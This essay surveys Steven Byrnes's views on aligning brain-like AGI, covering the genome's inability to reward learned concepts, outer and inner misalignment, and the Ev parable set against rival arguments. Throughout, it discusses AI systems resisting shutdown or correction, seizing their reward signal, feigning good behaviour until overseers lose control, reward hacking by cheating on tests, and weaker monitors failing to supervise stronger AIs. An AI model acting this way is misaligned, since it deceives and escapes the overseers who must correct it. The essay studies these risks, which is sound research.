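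In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador starts from the same limit on the genome's size but puts more weight on innate ability. The genome cannot list every connection, so it has to compress the wiring into rules, and Zador argues that these rules give animals much of their ability before they learn anything. The regular grid in Byrnes's correction shows how this could work, because a pattern that takes few bits to describe can cover any number of synapses. Edges have been around for as long as eyes have, as the commenter noted, so it would make sense for evolution to prepare the cortex for them.

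Byrnes objects that Zador discusses the brain as a whole and never considers that the cortex might be completely different from the brainstem. The objection is fair, but it does not rule out a cortex that gets a modest head start from the genome. Byrnes's case against such a head start depends on evidence from newborns and wiring, which is stronger for the cerebellum than for the cortex.

### Why the genome cannot reward a concept

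The argument about goals assumes only that the genome cannot encode where in the brain abstract concepts will end up, as Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, observes in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022). It holds even if the cortex starts with some built-in content.

Suppose it would be adaptive for people to want many descendants. The direct way to achieve this would be a circuit that makes any thought of having more descendants feel good. The circuit would have to connect to the neurons that represent "descendants", but the genome can't specify that connection, because neurons acquire that meaning during a person's life and nothing in the genome determines which ones will. Some people never learn the concept.

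The genome can connect circuits to things in predictable places, such as taste receptors and the retina. It can therefore reward many proxies for fitness, which are cues that went along with having descendants in the past. One is sweetness, which tends to indicate high-energy food.

Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about death, status and cheating on a partner. He considers whether concepts form in much the same place in everyone, so that the genome could specify where to detect them. But people blind from birth develop a very different layout, so a circuit that detected the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it. Blind people would then lack whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. Turner first put the chance that the genome has direct access to several such mental events at under 4%, raised it to 8% after talking to Richard Ngo, and later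 lowered it to 3%.

People do care about status and death, so drives must attach to learned concepts somehow. Byrnes proposes that this happens through "Thought Assessors", which Asterisk describes as circuits within the Learning Subsystem that learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Babies laugh at tickling, which combines a hint of danger with basic safety. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict laughter can later respond to jokes and awkward moments, which no innate circuit could recognise. Byrnes suggests there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

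A commenter on Turner's essay thought evolution solved the problem in a similar way, which he called proxy matching. A simple innate detector picks out roughly the right thing early in life, and a learned concept then takes over, as when a young bird imprints on its mother. This could explain attachment to a parent, whom a baby can see and hear. It is harder to think of an early cue that would pick out descendants who do not yet exist.

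### Whether AI developers can do better

Byrnes thinks that the programmers of a brain-like AGI will face the same problem as the genome. They might want the AGI to cure Alzheimer's disease, but "curing Alzheimer's" will be one unlabelled entry among millions in a world-model that no human wrote, and early in training the entry may not exist. The programmers therefore can't make the reward function refer to that entry when they write it.

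But developers can intervene after the learning has happened, which the genome cannot do. *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used* relies on this for language models. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. According to the essay, evolution could not increase our ancestors' desire for genetic fitness because they had no concept of it, but a language model has already learned something about kindness from human writing. The essay assumes that training strengthens whatever inside the model caused the approved answer, so it recommends prompting the model to play a kind character and then rewarding what that character says. It recommends doing this while the model is too weak to give good answers for ulterior motives. Later training, in mathematics for example,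 should then strengthen the model's desire to help along with its skill.

One person replied that early humans could count their grandchildren, which is a very good proxy for genetic fitness. Evolution could have used that concept, but it still did not make people want as many grandchildren as possible. The person felt somewhat better imagining a couple of grandchildren than none, but worse imagining 100, and said that wanting to read books influenced daily life far more.

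This is a good answer to the claim that evolution failed only because the concept was missing, but it does not show that developers will fail too. Even according to the reply, a network's weights affect its thoughts much more directly than genes affect a person's, although this advantage would probably shrink if future systems do more of their learning while in use.

Another commenter worried that training may strengthen a concept that only resembles kindness, such as "users rate this answer as kind", because the two agree in almost every training example. The essay acknowledges that even a small error about kindness could be disastrous in a powerful enough system, and therefore favors aiming for an AI that accepts correction. Nobody in the exchange proposed an experiment that could distinguish kindness from the concepts that resemble it.

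Byrnes works on brain-like AGI because he guesses that progress from the kind of training used for language models will level off before it produces AGI. At the end of 2025, he acknowledged in *My AGI safety research* that it had not leveled off yet. If language models are enough to produce AGI, his model of the brain has little relevance to AI safety, according to Asterisk.

### Attaching value to a concept directly

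Byrnes has his own proposal for coming back after the learning has happened. *Plan for mediocre alignment* (2023) starts with someone who hears the person they most admire say that the moon is awesome. Suddenly moon posters look appealing, and so does training as an astronaut, while a plot to blow up the moon is horrifying. In Byrnes's account, the brain has changed the value it gives to one concept, and this affects every thought that contains the concept. As a simplification, he treats the value of a thought as a weighted average,

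V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …,

where each v is the value of one concept in the thought and each w is its share of the whole.

Developers could do the same to an AGI. They would train it until it understood the phrase "human flourishing", perhaps from watching videos, and find the neurons that become active when someone says the words. After checking that these neurons represent flourishing itself rather than people talking about it, they would give that concept a very high value and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

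The AGI might then neglect to recharge its battery, so Byrnes would let useful habits regain some value by contributing to flourishing. He admits that the AGI might come to care about those habits for their own sake. The edit also has to happen after the AGI understands flourishing but before it is able and willing to resist. Byrnes did not know whether the plan would lead to a good future, but it was the least bad one he had. *We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, an essay from the same year, was more hopeful and singled it out as one of two specific and practical plans.

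By the end of 2025 Byrnes thought that the plan had "severe issues". His main concern was that the AGI keeps learning after the edit. "Human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations, and as the AGI learns more and thinks of stranger possibilities, some of them may apply where others don't. It might have to decide, for instance, whether the flourishing of people who have radically altered their bodies counts, and the developers would have no control over its decision.

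Developers could try to monitor an AGI through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Byrnes supports this research but warns against relying on it. Some of what an AGI knows may be impossible to put into words, like the instincts of a charismatic salesperson, and if each entry in the world-model takes careful study, developers will have millions to study. That is less of an obstacle to his plan, which only requires them to find one concept. But they would have to keep pausing the AGI to check that the concept still meant the same thing, and Byrnes expects a firm that did this to lose out to a more careless competitor "running 100,000 AGIs at full speed".

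## Where Byrnes still expects goals to go wrong

In a comment under *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes described two possible mismatches of goals, one between natural selection and the whole brain and the other, roughly, between the brainstem, which supplies rewards, and the neocortex, which learns from them. For AGI, he worried about the mismatch between the rewards and the learner. He wrote, "I don't think it's an easier problem, just different".

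Evolution shaped people's innate drives, and those drives shape each person's desires over a lifetime, so two steps separate natural selection from what people want. In *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025), Byrnes expects only one step between programmers and what an AGI wants, because the programmers will write its drives themselves as a reward function. By then he thought one step was probably better than two, but that nobody knew how to write a reward function that would stop the AGI from trying to kill everyone.

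### Outer and inner misalignment

Byrnes calls an AGI aligned if it has the motivations its designers meant it to have, whatever those are. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his introduction to brain-like AGI that he revised in January 2026, he divides the problem in two. Write U for how well a plan fits the designers' intentions, R for the reward the AGI would get for carrying it out, and V for the AGI's own learned estimate of how good the plan is. Then

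outer alignment means that R agrees with U, and

inner alignment means that V agrees with R.

The AGI chooses plans by V, so it reliably does what its designers intended only if both hold.

An AI that played the boat-racing game Coast Runners was outer-misaligned. It collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course, as its makers wanted. Inner misalignment could arise if programmers give an AGI a negative reward whenever they catch it lying. The AGI may learn that lying is bad or that getting caught is bad. Both lessons fit every reward it has received, but only the first gives it a reason not to tell a lie that nobody will discover.

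Hubinger and colleagues introduced these terms for systems in which an automated search produces the whole inner algorithm. Byrnes reused them for an AGI in which people write the learning algorithm and reward function. This difference can confuse readers who move between the two literatures.

Inner misalignment is a narrower problem for an AGI that never stops learning, because the reward corrects V as soon as the AGI does something new. Byrnes therefore thinks that inner misalignment matters mainly in two situations. The first is when the AGI does something that nobody can undo, such as editing its own reward function or sending a copy of itself elsewhere. The second is when it deliberately avoids trying something, as a person might refuse an addictive drug for fear of coming to want it. This weakens Yudkowsky's point that training cannot correct a goal that goes wrong only outside training,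 since a brain-like AGI would always be in training.

But the correction only pulls V towards R, so it can't fix a bad reward function. It can even do harm, because an AGI that predicted its rewards perfectly would see that it could get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal, which its designers certainly don't want it to do.

### The story of Ev

Byrnes replaces the evolution analogy with a story he first told in a 2023 comment and expanded in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. A demigod called Ev, who is intelligent but not all-knowing, designs human beings 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm, then spends a good deal of time on their innate drives. She wants them to avoid injury, so she makes pain unpleasant. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and makes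 sweetness rewarding when they are hungry. She tests her design on groups of humans in Africa, adjusts it until they do well, then leaves and returns in 2025 to check on them.

Ev stands for the future programmers of AGI, and the other parts correspond as in Byrnes's genome comparison. Her long absence stands for a period in which AGIs work things out and act on them without people understanding and approving each step.

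A designer who had given humans their drives would be surprised by much of what people do today. They eat ice cream, use hormonal birth control, and take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, and some care intensely about where Jupiter is in the sky.

These surprises have different causes. Ice cream is a case of outer misalignment, because the reward for sweetness works exactly as Ev designed it, but in a world with foods she never considered. Superstition is closer to inner misalignment, because people attach value to something that didn't cause their good or bad luck. With Ozempic and birth control, people understood part of their own design and changed it.

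Other animals mostly surprise Ev when something outside them changes, such as the climate. A burrowing species may slowly alter its own soil, but humans alter their conditions much faster because they build on what they learn. Their old drives make new options such as ice cream attractive, so they build factories and shops, and the next generation learns what to want in that changed world. Byrnes thinks this tends to produce things that satisfy drives more directly than earlier ones did, even though many people don't want to take cocaine.

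Byrnes hopes that programmers will do better than Ev, who arguably should have seen much of this coming, but he expects some of them to be careless about the drives they install. He also thinks the surprises look predictable mainly in hindsight. An AGI that can invent technologies will have options its programmers never thought of, so they can't check in advance how it would value them.

### Whether humans are a failure case

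Ev's story doesn't settle whether she should be disappointed, and writers on the evolution analogy disagree. Kaj Sotala argued in 2023 that genetic fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and was never the target of selection. On this view, evolution selected for particular drives that people still have, such as liking sweet things, eating when hungry and enjoying sex.

Jacob Cannell went further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He measures evolutionary success by the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts humans more than 10,000 times above a typical species of great ape. He judges by the result, so it doesn't matter to him that few people think about their genes. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, he argues, there should be ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants that died out, and he knows of none.

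A commenter objected that selection favours genes that increase their share of the next generation, and does not raise the total number of genes. If a gene's carriers have slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but every copy of it slightly lowers the number of offspring that everyone has, the gene will spread through the whole population, even if the species then goes extinct. Many people knowingly pass up chances to increase their own genes' share. Cannell replied that his argument did not depend on the exact measure, as long as humans had not scored zero.

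In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace defines selection more broadly, as a process that favours whatever tends to exist. She thinks humanity has a decent chance of lasting a very long time and spreading to other galaxies, which would make it a remarkable success by that standard.

According to one reply to Grace, this success offers little comfort because surviving and gaining territory are useful for almost any goal, so creatures with quite different goals from their designer's would do both. An AGI with the wrong goals could also be very good at surviving. Her argument would be reassuring only if what people want from an AGI were also useful for the AGI's own goals.

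Byrnes leaves the dispute open. If medicine one day replaced DNA with another molecule that can't get cancer, Ev's reaction would depend on whether she cared about DNA in particular. She is fictional, so anyone can decide that for her. Byrnes says the important point is that she would be surprised, and that AGI programmers might be too.

This conclusion is weak on its own, because surprises can be good. Vaccines would have surprised Ev, and they keep her humans alive. To argue that the surprises would be dangerous, Byrnes needs another premise, instrumental convergence, which he supplies in *The technical alignment problem*. An AGI with the goal of curing cancer has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off or changing its goal, and to acquire money and influence, because each of these makes a cure more likely. The same is true of most goals about the future state of the world. If this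 premise holds, mistakes in an AGI's goals won't lead to good and bad surprises equally often, because many different mistakes would give it the same reasons to resist correction.

How dangerous this is depends on what else the AGI wants. People also have preferences about how they act, such as wanting to be a good friend, and Byrnes thinks an AGI could have them too. He believes Yudkowsky underrates this possibility.

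### More hopeful conclusions from the same comparison

Quintin Pope agrees with Byrnes that a human lifetime of learning is a better guide to AI than evolution, but he draws a more optimistic conclusion from this. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) argues that humans advanced so suddenly because culture began to preserve some of what individuals learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost when they died. If a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that evolution takes for one. Even if culture saved only one part in 10,000 of that learning, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times as fast as it did through genes. AI developers don't discard learning on this scale, so Pope doesn't expect a similar jump from the same cause. He thinks progress could still become very fast in other ways, for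 example if AIs do AI research, but he expects most alignment methods to keep working through such changes.

Pope also denies that modern people show what happens when someone trains a mind in one environment and uses it in another. Each child learns afresh what to want, and today's children learn it around modern food and entertainment, not in ancient Africa. Ancient and modern people are therefore more like two separate training runs.

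This is a good objection to the usual evolution analogy, but it doesn't refute Ev's story. Her mistake was in the drives, which stayed the same while the world people learn in changed. A brain-like AGI would likewise keep learning from an old reward function in a world it had helped to change. Pope thinks no sane developer would build a powerful learner whose own objective leaves out human values and then let it run unsupervised. Byrnes expects people to start with whatever reward is easy to write, so the two disagree partly about how sensible developers will be.

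Byrnes also thinks that Pope explains only part of human progress. Pope covers how people pass ideas on, but says much less about how they tell good ideas from bad ones and build on the good ones. People are still doing this, so Byrnes expects that another 100,000 years would surprise Ev even more.

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment will probably generalise further than capabilities, the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim. As Byrnes summarises the argument, people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. An AI that has learned such preferences could therefore apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do, and ask when it is unsure.

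Byrnes accepts that an AGI could understand human wishes very well, but he doubts that it would adopt them. He borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove they created humanity and explain that they meant people to eat their own children. People would understand perfectly what the aliens wanted and would still fight them. Millidge's argument therefore works only if the AI already cares about what people want, and Byrnes thinks getting it to care is the hard part.

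A commenter on *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* thought Byrnes underrated how much developers can tell an AI. Ev had only a few crude drives to work with, while language models learn from court rulings, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt. The commenter also expected abilities to grow gradually, which would give developers time to correct each generation of models. Byrnes answered that he was talking about a change that had not yet happened, in which AIs start to learn without limit on their own, so the good behaviour of existing models could not show how that change would turn out. His answer is consistent, but it means that observing those models could not have proved him wrong.

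### Testing and supervision

Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years, whereas AGI developers can pay closer attention, and Byrnes accepts that this makes a large difference. He favours testing an AGI before release, but doubts that tests can give much confidence about a system that will keep learning. He has observed many people, and his own mind from the inside, but still has little idea what humanity will be like in the distant future.

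Developers now fix a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. For the boat, they might add rewards for passing points along the course. Byrnes thinks this approach will keep working for some time and then fail suddenly. A good enough planner takes obstacles into account. If it wants something its programmers don't, one obstacle is that they switch off misbehaving systems, so it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer stop it.

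Watching the AGI while it works could help more, but the supervisor would have to understand the work. Many researchers hope to have weaker, trusted AIs check samples of what a stronger one does. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has spent six months building up a company. Its decisions depend on everything it has learned about the business, so a supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand can't judge it without learning most of the same things. While learning them, the supervisor would meet the same new ideas that might have changed the AGI's goals.

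The difficulty varies with the work. A supervisor can run a program's tests or check a formal proof without knowing how its author came up with it. Byrnes's argument applies better to running a company or advising a government, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was good.

Byrnes adds that an AI's obedience would not be enough. Governments already pay for research on dangerous viruses that he thinks is far too risky, and an AI that simply followed their wishes would help with it.

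### Language models and agents trained on reward

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes agrees with most researchers that the language models of the time were generally about as nice as they seemed. He attributes this to their training, in which a model first learns to predict human writing and can then produce what it has learned to predict. People who write something kind are seldom preparing to betray the reader, so a model that imitates them usually won't be either.

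Byrnes illustrates how much of a model's ability comes from imitation with figures that he admits are partly made up. Before any training, a model might have a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a correct proof of a difficult theorem. Learning to imitate text raises this to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 30%. In bits, imitation contributes log₂(10⁴⁷), or about 156, and reinforcement learning contributes log₂(300), or about 8. Imitation contributes about 95% of the total in this example, somewhat less than the 99% he claims in general.

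A brain-like AGI would not imitate in this way. Byrnes asks the reader to picture a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that queuing leads to ice cream, which is useful if the observer already likes ice cream. But seeing Ahmed queue doesn't make the observer want to fit in with him or care whether he gets served. Most people do have such feelings, and Byrnes thinks this misleads them into treating those feelings as a normal part of intelligence. He expects an AGI without social drives to regard people as one more complicated thing to exploit. In June 2025 he called it "bizarrely over-optimistic" to put the chance of disaster at 50% or less. In February 2026 he published the essay *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence).

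In January 2026 Byrnes added that imitation makes a model safer but also limits what it can do, because language models "can't really 'figure things out'" far beyond what people already know. AI systems have since done so in mathematics. This makes it more important to know how much of their ability now comes from reinforcement learning, though it doesn't refute his account of where niceness comes from. He had warned in 2025 that training that rewards success by any means would gradually wear away what models had learned from human writing. Some early training of this kind had faulty tests, and models learned to pass them by cheating.

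In *Foom & Doom 2* he also cited reports from heavy users that the "reasoning" models of the time lied and cheated much more than the previous generation. He expected developers to fix the faulty tests, and thought that using AIs to help supervise training might improve matters further. But he did not know whether this kind of training could ever make models more capable without making them more inclined to scheme.

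Such reports don't help much in choosing between the analogies, because both imply that an agent may pursue a high score in ways its makers did not intend. When a model cheats, we also can't tell from that alone whether the reward was badly written or the model learned the wrong thing from a well-written one. And all these models were first trained to imitate human text, which has no counterpart in evolution or in the AGI that Byrnes expects.

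### Giving an AGI human-like social drives

Since imitation won't make a brain-like AGI kind, Byrnes looks for a reward function that would. Developers could give an AGI social and moral drives resembling human ones, then accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection. Byrnes half-jokingly calls this a "cop-out option" because it gives up on predicting the result. He points out that people already accept a similar arrangement with their descendants. Nobody knows what the next generation will decide to do, but most people are content to leave the future to it.

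Byrnes thinks the genome builds compassion and respect for norms into the brain's rewards with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. One of his main research projects is working out what those lines are. Almost every reward function in current use scores only what an agent does or what happens in the world. Byrnes believes any such function would lead a brain-like AGI to scheme, because the function can't distinguish good behaviour from bad behaviour that goes unnoticed. He thinks human social drives also respond to what a person is thinking.

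The comparison with descendants offers limited reassurance, because each human generation grows up among older people who can restrain it, and no young person can make thousands of copies of themselves. Even faithfully copied human drives might not stay directed at humans. Byrnes worries that AI companions with expressive faces and voices could satisfy people's need for friendship and status more easily than other people do. If that can happen to humans, he writes, it could happen to an AGI with the same social instincts.
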